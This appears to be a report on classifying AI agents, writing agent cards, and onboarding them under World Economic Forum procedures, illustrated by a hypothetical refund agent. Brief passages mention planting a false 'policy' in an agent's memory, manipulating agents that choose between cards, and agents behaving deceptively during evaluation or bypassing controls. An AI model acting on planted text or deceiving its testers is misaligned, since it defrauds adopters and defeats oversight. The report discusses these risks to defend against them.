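| Predictability (same inputs, same outputs) | Missing | Missing | Called "consistency"; "predictability" means how well the agent's confidence matches its success |
| Autonomy | Autonomy, graded by what the agent does without oversight | The whole scale, graded by the user's part | Autonomy, with four different scales |
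| Authority | Partly inside efficacy | Left out; access to tools counts as "agency" | Partly inside environmental interaction and safety metrics |
| Environment (simple to complex) | Part of efficacy: simulated, mediated or physical | A condition of the certificate | Environmental interaction, meaning how the agent perceives and changes its surroundings |
| Missing | Goal complexity | Controls required at each level | Goal-directed behaviour, learning and temporal coherence |

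Authority is the Forum's most useful addition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to it when they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. The Forum would call that a difference in authority, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a difference in efficacy, or causal impact. If the refund agent's €100 limit exists only in its instructions, the agent can pay more than the shop allows. A record would need to cover both authority and efficacy to show the limit and the agent's ability to exceed it.

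Feng and colleagues deliberately leave permissions out of their classification. They use "agency" for an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on its tools, and argue that agency and autonomy can be adjusted separately to govern an agent. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

Lassiter and Bent's survey covers authority less directly. It places tool use under environmental interaction, but the metrics mostly measure whether the agent picked the right tool and filled in the right details, so a refund agent could score perfectly while using a tool it should never have had. The survey addresses permission through a safety metric called compliance, the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a set of constraints. Someone has to write those constraints first, which in the Forum's terms means deciding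 the agent's authority.

### Measuring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy without running the agent. They inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and rated each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions available and the environment the application runs in. The other three concern oversight: how agents' interactions are organised, whether a person is in the loop, and how easily people can see what the system is doing.

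Many of the ratings came from specific settings, such as AutoGen's "human_input_mode", which has three possible values. "Always" makes an agent seek a person's input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until a person ends the task, and "never" lets it run without waiting for anyone. Eight of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven got it for running without a person in the loop. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so a provider's defaults may matter as much as the options it offers.

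Reading code takes little effort and can't cause any harm, but you can't tell from a setting which approvals matter. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Feng and colleagues add that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. A shop that buys a closed product may also be unable to see the code.

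### Measuring autonomy from use

Autonomy on its own is a poor guide to danger. In a study by Anthropic, Claude scored 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy, on a 10-point scale, and for risk. Automated checks on whether a system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

The scores are rough. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each number and treats the scores as useful only for comparing actions. Claude also saw each call in isolation, so it couldn't tell whether a person later reviewed the result in another system. It sometimes wrongly concluded that a human was involved.

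Anthropic also timed how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can finish the same work sooner without being less autonomous.

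The shop could collect better figures for its own purposes, such as the share of refunds that no employee sees and how often the employee who reviews the larger ones overrules the agent. If the overrule rate falls to zero, it could mean either that the agent has become very good or that the employee has stopped checking.

### Do raters agree?

No published study seems to have had independent people classify the same agents using the Forum's dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles or Feng and colleagues' levels. The closest is the code inspection by Cihon and colleagues, in which three researchers scored all ten applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By attribute, it was 0.67 for how agents' interactions are organised, 0.65 for the person in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for visibility and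 0.30 for actions.

The overall figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability, since the five separate figures average 0.54. The result for actions is the most worrying, because what an agent can do is the closest of the five to authority. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did for actions, so the 0.30 may exaggerate the disagreement. But the ratings for the person in the loop were nearly as lopsided, and agreement on them was much better. Cihon and colleagues blame custom tools and additional frameworks, which make it hard to tell from the code what an application can do. Ten applications are also too few for precise estimates.

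Two other studies used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between raters on related judgements. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters sorted developers' answers about how much AI autonomy they would accept into five levels. They weren't judging agents, and their agreement was very high, at 0.93. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged work tasks, with at least two experts per task. Alpha was only 0.539 for how far current AI could automate a task and 0.511 for how much human involvement it would need. Sorting developers' stated preferences is probably much easier than judging what an AI system can do.

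Staufer and colleagues found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields in their index of agents, or just under 3%, but that figure covers all fields, including plain facts such as prices and release dates. The second person reviewed entries that someone else had already written, which is a weaker test than having two people rate each agent separately.

### One level or a profile?

A single level is easy to put in a contract or a certificate, and a buyer can learn from Feng and colleagues' version which controls to expect. A profile holds more information but, like the Forum's ratings, often can't be used to rank two agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems, and only three of the six possible pairs can be ranked.

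Raters also have more chances to disagree when a scheme has more dimensions. If two raters had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of four dimensions, and the chances were independent, they would produce identical profiles only about 41% of the time. But a profile at least shows where they disagree. Cihon and colleagues' raters mostly agreed about the person in the loop and often disagreed about actions, which a single combined rating would have hidden.

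Most adopters would do better to assign levels to actions rather than to the agent as a whole. The shop's employee would then be an observer for refunds of up to €100 and an approver for larger ones. Assigning levels this way removes the need to choose between A.3 and A.4, and it accommodates products that span several levels. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, similarly grants a level separately for each class of task once the agent's test results meet a set standard, and automatically lowers the level if later tests or evidence from real use show a decline.

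*Soei*'s levels also bring new permissions, so an agent at the top level may release software without anyone approving each change. Tying permissions to levels is convenient for a software team, but the shop should record the refund limit separately, because it can't be inferred from the employee's role.

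## What should an agent card contain?

The A2A card is the most established kind of agent card. It lets one agent find another and send it a task, but it has no field for basic information such as a refund limit. Several fuller formats cover much of what it leaves out, but none covers everything the shop would need to know before deploying the refund agent.

### The A2A card

According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), more than 150 organisations support the A2A protocol, and its version 1.0 became final in March 2026. In this version, the agent card is a file with 14 top-level fields. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* marks eight of them as required.

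| Field | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | The agent's name |
| description | Yes | The agent's purpose, in ordinary language |
| version | Yes | The agent's version number |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses where callers can reach the agent, in order of preference |
| capabilities | Yes | Optional features of the protocol that the agent supports |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | Types of data the agent accepts, such as plain text |
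| defaultOutputModes | Yes | Types of data the agent returns |
| skills | Yes | A list of things the agent can do |
| provider | No | The name and website of the organisation behind the agent |
| documentationUrl | No | A link to further documentation |
| securitySchemes | No | Ways for a caller to log in |
| securityRequirements | No | The login and access rights a caller needs |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures on the card |
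| iconUrl | No | A link to an icon |

The "capabilities" field covers features of the protocol, such as whether the agent can send its answer in pieces as it works. The "skills" field describes what the agent can do for a customer. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and can also have example requests, its own data types and its own login requirements. The refund agent might have a skill called "Refund claims", with the keywords "refund" and "return" and the example "My vase arrived broken".

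Suppose a customer asks her shopping assistant to claim a refund. The assistant downloads the card for the shop's agent from a standard location on the shop's website, or gets it from a registry. Its software copies the card's text into a language model's input and uses the model to judge from the name, description and skills whether the shop's agent can handle the claim. The software then picks the first interface on the card's list that it can use, logs in if necessary and sends the claim. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that all of this can happen without anyone reviewing the card.

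The protocol enforces a card's claims about communication much more strictly than its claims about ability. If a card doesn't list push notifications (automatic updates on a task) and a caller requests them, the agent has to return a specific error. Ghumare therefore calls the capabilities field "a promise". The protocol has no comparable rule for an agent that does a listed task badly, such as handling refunds. Google Cloud defines skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for how likely. Ghumare describes the example requests as closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

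The card also has no dedicated field for autonomy, limits of authority, test results or known failures. Its two security fields cover what a caller needs in order to use the agent, but not what the agent may do once it has a claim.

A provider can still disclose the missing facts. It could write the €100 limit into the description, link to a longer document, or offer an extended card to callers who have logged in. It could also define an extension, which adds new fields under a unique identifier. But a caller that doesn't recognise the extension can't interpret the new fields, and omissions are hard to notice in free text. If the card has a field for known failures, a buyer can see when the provider has left it blank.

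### Fuller formats

Staufer and colleagues list 45 fields for the AI Agent Index. Four record why an agent qualified for the index, such as its developer's market value. The other 41 describe the agent in six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety and evaluation. Field entries average 14 words when there is information to report.

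The sample entry for Claude Code shows why plain facts are often more useful than ratings. Its autonomy level is "L1-L4", which covers most of the scale. The approvals field is far more informative because it lists what Claude Code needs permission to do: run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder. The benchmark field is less helpful because it only refers readers to the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5.

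*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes something like a nutrition label for agents. It has 79 fields in ten categories: identity, the underlying model, classification, capabilities, login and permissions, compliance, performance, supply chain, verification and extensions. Grogan calls this a "minimum viable" schema. It includes useful entries that the A2A card lacks, such as known limitations, error rate and the scope of the agent's work. But it has no field for memory or for the agent's own version. The field called "version" holds the version of the AgentFacts format.

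A buyer who asks for "AgentFacts" should also check which format the provider means. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include Grogan, uses the same name for a separate format designed for a proposed internet-wide index of agents.

The template in *Agent Cards*, by Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy (2025), is closer to what the shop needs. It was written for the workshops of MICAI, a Mexican AI conference, and has 13 sections, including memory, tools, known limitations and evaluation. Its example is TaxBot, an assistant for tax advisers and their clients, which may draft emails to clients and open case tickets by itself but needs approval to submit a tax return or change a client's profile. A manager can understand these rules immediately and disagree with them if necessary.

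The TaxBot example is weaker on evaluation. The template has room for the test data, the date of the last run and the results, but the example gives only targets, such as a "hallucination rate" below 1%, so a buyer can't tell how well TaxBot performs. The hallucination target is also unclear, because it could mean 1% of answers, sentences or individual facts. The example doesn't name TaxBot's model either.

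### Rules instead of capabilities

A list of an agent's capabilities doesn't specify which actions it is permitted to take. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that consists largely of operating rules for one deployment. Its ten sections include the scope, the rules, obligations (such as notifying users), monitoring, performance targets and the procedure for changing the card. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, what the action affects, the condition under which the rule applies, and whether to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person.

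Mavračić's banking example is similar to the refund agent. A payments agent may pay up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the recipient isn't new and several risk measures are acceptable. It must escalate payments with a high risk score and payments of 1,000 or more to a new recipient. It must refuse a payment if the customer hasn't passed the identity checks or the payment matches a sanctions list.

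These rules are precise enough for a reader to find gaps in them. The published conditions for allowing, escalating or denying a payment don't cover a low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient, or one of 2,500 to a familiar recipient. Mavračić publishes only a selection of the rules, so the full card may cover both cases. Still, the shop should give its own rules a default, such as passing any claim they don't cover to an employee.

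A written rule can also differ from what the system enforces. Mavračić describes the card both as something the agent reads and something a separate program can enforce, so the shop would still have to ask which applies to its €100 limit. The banking card has a target of 1% for payment attempts that end up violating its policy, which would be odd if a program reliably blocked every violation. Mavračić's validator checks that a card is complete and that its dates make sense, but not whether the bank's payment system uses the same limit.

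The shop is responsible for writing these rules, and the World Economic Forum's ACAP is a similar record of an adopter's decisions. The provider has to describe the agent well enough for the shop to decide sensibly.

### A minimum declaration

A card's capability declaration covers what the agent can do, how well and within what limits. A reasonable test for including an item is whether the shop could give the agent the wrong task, permissions or amount of supervision without it. An icon and the developer's market value fail this test. Price and response time matter to a buyer, but they can go in the contract. Ten items pass, and the table shows which formats have a place for them.

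| Item | A2A card | AI Agent Index | AgentFacts | MICAI template | Policy Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Yes | Name and release dates | Name, but no agent version | Yes | Version of the card only |
| Model and components | No | Yes | Yes | Components, but no entry for the model | Optional links |
| Intended and excluded uses | Intended only | Advertised use and usage policies | Scope of work | Scope boundaries | Yes |
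| Tools and permissions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | As rules |
| Memory | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Autonomy settings | No | Level and approvals | Three broad levels | Approvals | As rules |
| Test results | No | Yes | Scores, but no test conditions | Yes | Targets only |
| Known failures | No | Incidents and vulnerabilities | Yes, for the model | Yes | No |
| Human contact | Provider's website, optional | Developer's website | No | Only in the example | Owner of the card |
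| Date and triggers for revision | No | Date of latest update | Update and expiry dates | Release and test dates | Yes |

The declaration should state the agent's version because any other entry may stop being true when the agent is updated. For this reason, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered their agents, rates a single released version. If the provider updates the refund agent, the shop needs to know that last month's test results are for an earlier version.

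The model and components matter because changing the harness can change an agent's performance even when the model stays the same. An agent can also use several models. *AGENT-O* (2026), a card format for healthcare agents, records each model's role separately from its technical specification and from where it runs. Suppose the refund agent uses a small model to sort emails and a larger one to decide claims. If the provider replaces only the small model, the shop can focus its new tests on sorting.

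Excluded uses are more informative than intended uses, which providers readily describe because they help to sell the agent. Grogan gives the example of an agent that prepares quarterly reports for a financial regulator and should not make trading decisions or look at customer data. For the refund agent, the provider might exclude claims that a product injured someone, which can look like ordinary refund requests at first but could lead to lawsuits.

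Tools and permissions need an entry because they determine how much damage the agent can do. The provider should list the permissions it requests, since only the shop can grant them, and specify whether each limit is in the agent's instructions or in the system the agent connects to. The entry should also cover what happens when a tool fails. If the payment service is slow to respond and the agent tries again, a customer could receive two refunds. A format on Hugging Face, also called Agent Cards, includes error recovery among the things a card should describe.

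Memory affects privacy and behaviour. TaxBot keeps summaries of its sessions for 30 days and masks personal information when it arrives. The shop would want to know what the refund agent stores, for how long, and whether it masks personal information. It would also want to know whether notes from one customer's claim can influence the next customer's. If they can, a fraudster could plant a false "policy" in one conversation and benefit from it in another.

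A list of actions that need approval describes an agent's autonomy better than a level does, as the Claude Code and TaxBot examples show. The provider should give the default settings and the alternatives, because the shop may never change the defaults.

An agent card should list known failures alongside test results, so that the shop can see when the agent fails as well as how often. If the provider discloses that the agent misreads the returns deadline when an order arrives in two parcels, the shop can send those orders to an employee. It couldn't identify those orders from a 94% success rate alone. Known failures need their own entry, separate from security incidents, because a security report wouldn't cover a fault like misreading a deadline.

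The last two items, a human contact and a date, are easy to overlook. The declaration needs a human contact because someone has to respond quickly if the agent starts paying wrong refunds at two in the morning, and a link to the provider's website won't help. It needs a date so that readers can tell how old the information is. The provider might change the model a day later, so the declaration should also list the events that trigger a revision.

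### The refund agent's declaration

The provider of the refund agent could fit all ten items into a short table. The agent and the details here are hypothetical. The last column gives the basis for each entry.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Release record |
| Model and components | One general-purpose language model, with its exact version; harness 3.2; instructions 14 | Release record |
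| Intended and excluded uses | Refund claims to online shops, in English or German. Excluded: injuries, legal threats and suspected fraud, which go to a person | Tested on 60 excluded cases; 57 reached a person |
| Tools and permissions requested | Read orders; send email from one address; pay refunds up to a limit in the payment service (default €100) | 50 test payments above the limit, all rejected |
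| Memory | Keeps notes on each claim for 90 days; doesn't use them for other customers | Documentation only |
| Autonomy settings | Pays up to the limit without approval and passes larger claims to a person. The shop can require approval for every payment | Both settings tested |
| Test results | Right decision and amount in all three runs for 376 of 400 claims (94%) | Provider's own test, September 2026 |
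| Known failures | Misreads the deadline when an order arrives in two parcels; often accepts edited photographs | Same test |
| Human contact | A named engineer, on call day and night, who can suspend the agent | Provider's commitment |
| Date and triggers for revision | 1 October 2026. Revise after any change to the model, instructions, tools or defaults, after a serious failure, or after six months | Provider's commitment |

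The last column is based on an idea from Naik and colleagues, who rate 40 capabilities of an agent, such as whether it can run without limit. They separately grade the strength of the evidence in up to seven "stripes", from documentation to independent testing. When they applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, no agent could earn more than two stripes, because the higher grades require evidence from actual runs. They couldn't determine a level for 12 of the 30 because the input to the language models used as judges didn't include the necessary files.

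The scheme is new, and Naik and colleagues haven't yet validated its levels, but a buyer can use the distinction without the stripes. In the refund agent's declaration, the entries on memory and on the payment limit both sound reassuring, but only the one on the payment limit is supported by a test, so the shop knows to ask about memory. The shop can also see that three of the 60 excluded cases never reached a person, which might worry it more than the 94%.

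### Claims that someone can test

A provider might claim in a brochure that its agent "handles refunds accurately". Nobody can show that this is false, because the brochure doesn't specify a standard of accuracy, and an agent that gets four in five refund claims right is accurate by some standards.

A buyer can't repeat a performance measurement without knowing the task and the conditions, so a number alone isn't enough. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list unsupported performance figures, such as "94.7% accuracy", among the ways to manipulate an agent that is choosing between cards. The decimal point makes the claim look measured.

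A testable version would read: "In September 2026 we ran version 3.2, with its standard instructions and tools, three times on each of 400 past claims of up to €100 from three online shops. For 376 claims (94%), all three runs matched the decision and amount that two experienced employees had agreed on." The shop could run the same test on its own past claims and compare the results.

Each detail rules out a way of making the agent look better than it is. The task matters because a provider could count a claim as handled once the agent has replied to the customer, even if the agent paid the wrong amount. The conditions matter because claims from a shop that sells only books are probably easier to handle than claims about broken vases. Without the version number, the provider could keep advertising results from an agent it no longer sells.

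The reported success rate also depends on how the provider counts. Suppose the agent made 36 mistakes in the 1,200 runs, spread over 24 claims, and got 4 of those claims wrong every time. The provider could truthfully report that the agent succeeded in all three runs for 94% of claims, in 97% of runs, or at least once for 99% of claims. The shop will run each real claim only once, so 97% is the best estimate of how often the agent will be right. The 94% is also useful, as a measure of how many claims the agent can be trusted to get right repeatedly.

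The more claims a provider tests, the more confidence the result deserves. If the 400 claims are a fair sample, the true share that the agent gets right in all three runs is probably between 91% and 96%. A provider whose agent got 19 of only 20 claims right could advertise a slightly better 95%, but the true share could plausibly be from 76% to 99%. Running the same 20 claims fifty times wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't show how the agent handles other claims.

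A good declaration also separates kinds of mistake. Suppose the agent refused or underpaid a valid claim in 24 of the 36 failed runs and paid too much in the other 12. In a month with 1,000 similar claims, the shop should expect to treat about 20 customers unfairly and overpay about 10. The overpayments would cost at most €1,000, because each refund is at most €100. The shop might care more about the 20 customers, but it could not have learned about them from the "94%" alone.

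### The costs of a card

Somebody has to keep the card accurate, and a single review date doesn't suit every fact on it because some change much faster than others. Grogan proposes separate expiry times. Performance figures might refresh every few minutes, while compliance certificates could stay valid for months. Raskar and colleagues let some network addresses expire after only 30 to 60 seconds. Such short expiry times make sense for a machine-readable file, but no employee can update a document that often.

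The provider can reduce the work by having its software fill in the version, the model and the list of tools with each release. Similarly, the shop can have the payment service read the €100 limit from the same record that employees consult, so that the limit it applies always matches the one they see. Updating the test results is more expensive. If the provider had to repeat 1,200 runs and check the answers after every small change to the instructions, it might release fewer improvements or stop reporting changes. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small set of tests after minor changes and all of them after a change of model, as long as the card specifies which tests the provider ran on which version.

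Disclosure also has risks. A fraudster who read the refund agent's declaration would learn to claim €99 and attach an edited photograph. If the declaration included the full instructions, it could also help a competitor. But the shop needs to know about the weakness with photographs more than almost anything else on the card, and hiding it wouldn't stop fraudsters from finding it by trial and error.

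The best solution is probably to give different readers different versions. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* suggests that a registry could return a limited card to the public and a more detailed one to a partner who has logged in, and version 1.0 of the protocol supports extended cards for this too. The public A2A card could then describe how to submit a claim, while the shop could receive the full declaration under a confidentiality agreement. The provider can also keep its instructions private and still show when they change, by including the "prompt hash" from the MICAI template, a short code computed from the text of the instructions. If the provider edits the instructions, the code changes, so the shop can tell that it has a different agent.

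Providers can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information. A provider has good reason not to publish its agent's weak points, but much less reason to withhold them from a customer who is about to let the agent spend money. If the provider refuses to share them even under a confidentiality agreement, the customer should treat the entry as blank.

Finally, people may not read a long card. At 14 words per field, the 41 descriptive fields in the AI Agent Index come to about 570 words, which is manageable for one agent. An AgentFacts card would be about 1,100 words at the same rate, so a company with thirty agents would have 33,000 words to read. Grogan expects different readers to use different parts. A consumer, for example, might read only the model and the safety classification. That helps if readers know which parts they need, but an employee at the shop could easily read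 the sections on compliance and supply chain and miss the one line about edited photographs.

Even a short agent card can be hard to understand. One policy on the TaxBot card reads "gamma=-3.0 until verify+readiness>=tau", which is meaningless to most of the people who would have to approve the agent. A program may need that line, but a manager needs a sentence explaining when TaxBot will defer to a person. Providers would do better to write a one-page declaration for people and keep the technical details in a separate file with the same version number. The page should list known failures and permissions near the top, because they are most likely to change what the shop does.

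## How do a classification and a card guide testing and onboarding?

The online shop has its own ratings of the refund agent and the provider's declaration of what the agent can do. It still has to decide what to test, how closely to supervise the agent and how much the agent may pay out. The World Economic Forum proposed one procedure for these decisions in its white paper of November 2025 and a rather different one in its playbook six months later.

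### From ratings to safeguards

The World Economic Forum's white paper has four "pillars": classification, evaluation, risk assessment and governance. Classification describes the agent and its setting. Evaluation measures how well the agent performs in conditions like those it will face. Risk assessment uses both to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Governance turns the results into safeguards and makes particular people responsible for them.

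To evaluate an agent, the provider first screens it for basic abilities such as planning and tool use. The agent then works in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates real work but can't affect it. If it does well there, it moves to a controlled deployment, where it handles real work under close monitoring and people check that its decisions match human or established ones. Full deployment comes only after the agent has proved reliable, and the adopter needs a fallback in case it fails. Throughout, an audit log records what the agent did and why.

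The shop can use its ratings to choose the tests. If it rated the environment "complex" because customers may lie, it should include dishonest claims in the sandbox. If it rated the agent "non-deterministic", it should run each claim several times. The white paper doesn't make these links, so the shop has to work them out itself. The paper's evaluation example presents a coding assistant's ratings next to a list of tests without connecting any test to a rating.

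Risk assessment has five steps: define the context, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them and manage them. For example, the refund agent may accept edited photographs. The shop defines the context partly by deciding how much it can afford to lose this way, say €500 a month. It identifies the risk from the provider's list of known failures. It analyses the risk by estimating that ten customers a month will send an edited photograph and receive €700 in total. It then evaluates the risk as too high, because the estimate exceeds the €500 limit. To manage the risk, the shop sends every claim above €50 that relies on a photograph to an employee. Four of the ten dishonest customers claim less than that, so about €140 a month remains as residual risk.

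The analysis step uses the ratings for autonomy, authority, predictability and context, but the white paper gives no formula for converting them into a likelihood or a cost. The Forum acknowledges that setting clear thresholds for tolerable risk "remains a central challenge".

The Forum lists nine areas of governance in which every agent needs basic safeguards. The agent should have access only to what its task requires, and a unique identifier so that people can trace its actions. The adopter should check that the agent complies with the law, test it, log its actions, assign people to oversee it, and plan for its updates and retirement. The adopter should also be able to explain the agent's behaviour and do the work by hand if the agent fails.

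The white paper describes how safeguards should increase for riskier agents. For example, basic logging becomes real-time monitoring, and fixed checklists become predictive models of risk. A person approves each action in riskier or less predictable settings ("human in the loop"), and watches and can intervene in more stable ones ("human on the loop"). But the Forum doesn't define the boundaries between levels, so a shop that has rated its agent "high" for autonomy and "low" for authority can't look up which safeguards it needs beyond the basic ones.

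### Risk tiers with cut-offs

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, sets cut-offs for high, medium and low risk. A user scores an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (how widely a failure could do harm). The user also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. An agent is high risk if any score is 3 or its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise, it is medium risk if its highest score is 2 and low risk if every score is 1.

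ARC also averages the twelve scores and puts an agent in the medium tier if the average is at least 1.5. This rule never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts it in the medium or high tier.

The highest score decides the risk level because an average could hide a serious risk behind many minor ones. In one of ARC's examples, a system that advises people on decisions averages only 1.42 but is high risk because it handles regulated data. The disadvantage is that a 3 on any of the twelve scores makes an agent high risk. Of the seven typical agents in ARC's examples, four are high risk and three are medium risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is medium risk, because it retains information from the current session and may process confidential code.

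The refund agent's tier depends on whether the shop follows ARC's example or its scoring rubric. The example agent, which handles payments and claims, scores 1 for action authority and is placed in the medium tier. In the rubric, however, a 1 means "read-only or advisory" and full authority to execute transactions scores 3, so the 1 looks like a mistake. The refund agent also deals with the public, which scores 3 for blast radius, so it is high risk whatever its action authority. ARC's controls for that tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, possibly with board approval. Those are heavy controls for an agent that pays refunds of up to €100. The tier would be the same with a limit of €10 or €500, so it can't help the shop choose a limit.

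ARC's seven profiles are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report a trial on real agents. It acknowledges that different users may score the same agent differently. The Responsible AI Institute, which developed ARC, has since set up a sandbox for banks that begins with the same twelve dimensions. People from NatWest and U.S. Bank help lead the project, but no results appear to be public yet. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has an unrelated framework also called ARC. *ARCvisor* (2025) presents software for applying that framework and reports an initial internal evaluation of its usability, consistency and time savings, but those findings don't apply to the TrustX framework.

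### What an agent can do and what it may do

By May 2026 the World Economic Forum had shifted its focus to authorisation. It reports in its playbook that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of, but often have no consistent way to decide what it is authorised to do in a particular workflow. For example, the refund agent can pay anyone who has placed an order, but the shop still has to decide whether to let it pay a customer who has already claimed six refunds this year.

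The Forum's solution is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. If the shop also used the agent for claims from wholesale customers, it would write another ACAP, probably with different limits.

The ACAP also repurposes the agent card as the developer's technical contribution to the authorisation. The Forum points out that agent cards, model cards and system cards do not record how much authority an agent has in a specific use case, so the adopter has to add that.

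The ACAP does not include the white paper's rating scales. It still records autonomy and authority, but as written entries, such as how far ahead the agent may plan and whether it may contact outsiders, export data or spend money. This is an improvement because two people can check such entries.

The adopter still has to assign a risk tier, which determines how much evidence is needed before launch. The playbook doesn't define the tiers either. The Forum recommends that organisations use their existing risk categories and approval thresholds, adding to them for AI where necessary. That suits a bank with a risk department but gives a small shop little help.

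An ACAP has seven sections. The table shows how the shop might fill them in, with hypothetical details.

| Section | What it covers | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and owner | Version 3.2 handles refund claims, except those involving injuries, legal threats or suspected fraud. Owner: head of customer service |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | EU customers writing in English or German; order database, email account and payment service; names, addresses and order histories |
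| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | Permitted: refunds up to €100. Conditional: larger refunds, with an employee's approval. Prohibited: changing bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How systems enforce those limits | The payment service rejects larger refunds without approval and stops the agent at €2,000 a day. Staff can suspend the agent |
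| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Evidence needed for launch and for wider authority | At least 96% of test runs correct; every excluded claim reaches a person |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Records of the agent in operation | Every payment and the reason for it, every known mistake, every change of version or limit |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals and review dates | Head of customer service and finance manager; review every six months and after any change of model |

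Section C also contains a register of consequential events, such as payments. For each one, the shop records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The register should include the agent's emails too, because they can't be unsent.

### Taking the refund agent through the gates

The World Economic Forum divides the work into three phases, each ending in a gate with requirements the adopter has to meet. If the agent doesn't meet them, the team goes back to earlier steps.

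During the "system design and assessment" phase, the shop completes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests for sections D and E. The deployment's owner and the person accountable for its risks must both approve the draft. In a very small shop, one person may hold both roles, which would defeat the purpose of having two approvals.

The design gate requires a technical control to enforce every limit on the agent's authority. The payment service can enforce the €100 limit. But the Forum also counts speaking for the organisation as a form of authority, and the shop doesn't want its agent promising vouchers to angry customers. A payment limit can't stop the agent from making such a promise in an email. The shop could have a second AI model check outgoing emails, but the Forum doesn't accept AI-based oversight as the only safeguard for a critical limit. A stricter solution is to have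 the agent fill in approved templates instead of writing freely. Its emails would be less personal, but it couldn't promise anything that the templates don't contain.

In the "prepare and deploy" phase, engineers build the controls and check that the agent can't bypass them. The agent then goes into a sandbox that resembles the real system but prevents irreversible actions. The Forum wants the tests to include ambiguous requests, missing information, failing tools and deliberate attacks, and to account for agents that may behave deceptively during evaluation. Each result has to be linked to the exact version and configuration that produced it.

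Suppose the shop connects the agent to a copy of the payment service that moves no money, and gives it 300 ordinary past claims and 60 excluded claims, which it should pass to a person. The agent handles 97% of the ordinary runs correctly. But it pays two of the excluded claims, including one in which the customer mentions in her last sentence that the broken vase cut her hand. The agent fails the launch gate because section E requires every excluded claim to reach a person. The shop adds ordinary software that looks for words about injuries and sends those claims to staff, then repeats the tests on the new configuration.

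The launch gate also requires an operations owner to be on call and staff to have practised pausing the agent, revoking its access and reverting the workflow. The shop also needs to decide in advance what happens if the operations owner and the risk owner disagree. They could easily disagree on a busy day in January, when suspending the agent would leave hundreds of customers waiting.

The playbook has no separate stage for the controlled deployment that the white paper describes, but it calls for cautious settings at launch. The shop would do well to combine the two by having an employee approve every payment in the first month. At two minutes per claim, the employee would spend about 33 hours on 1,000 claims, and the shop would learn how the agent handles real customers before letting it pay them without approval.

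The last phase, "monitor and improve", continues for as long as the shop uses the agent. The logs have to be good enough for the shop to reconstruct any consequential event, including the information and tools the agent used, who approved the action and what happened next. The shop repeats its tests at set intervals and investigates near misses as well as mistakes. It has to authorise the agent again after a new tool, a change in scope or a serious incident. When the shop retires the agent, it has to revoke the agent's access and hand over any unfinished claims.

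### Raising the limit to €500

Six months after launch, the head of customer service asks to raise the agent's limit from €100 to €500. The agent has done well with small claims, and staff are struggling to keep up with the larger ones. The World Economic Forum calls the requirements for such a change "promotion gates". The shop has to specify in section E what evidence would justify wider authority, collect that evidence, and record new approvals in section G. The playbook sets no numerical standard for this evidence, so the shop has to choose its own.

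The agent's record on small claims is weak evidence of how it will handle larger ones. Expensive products may break in different ways, and a customer has more reason to lie for €500 than for €50. The shop needs to test the agent on larger claims before letting it pay them. It could have the agent draft a decision on each claim between €100 and €500 while an employee decides the same claim without seeing the draft.

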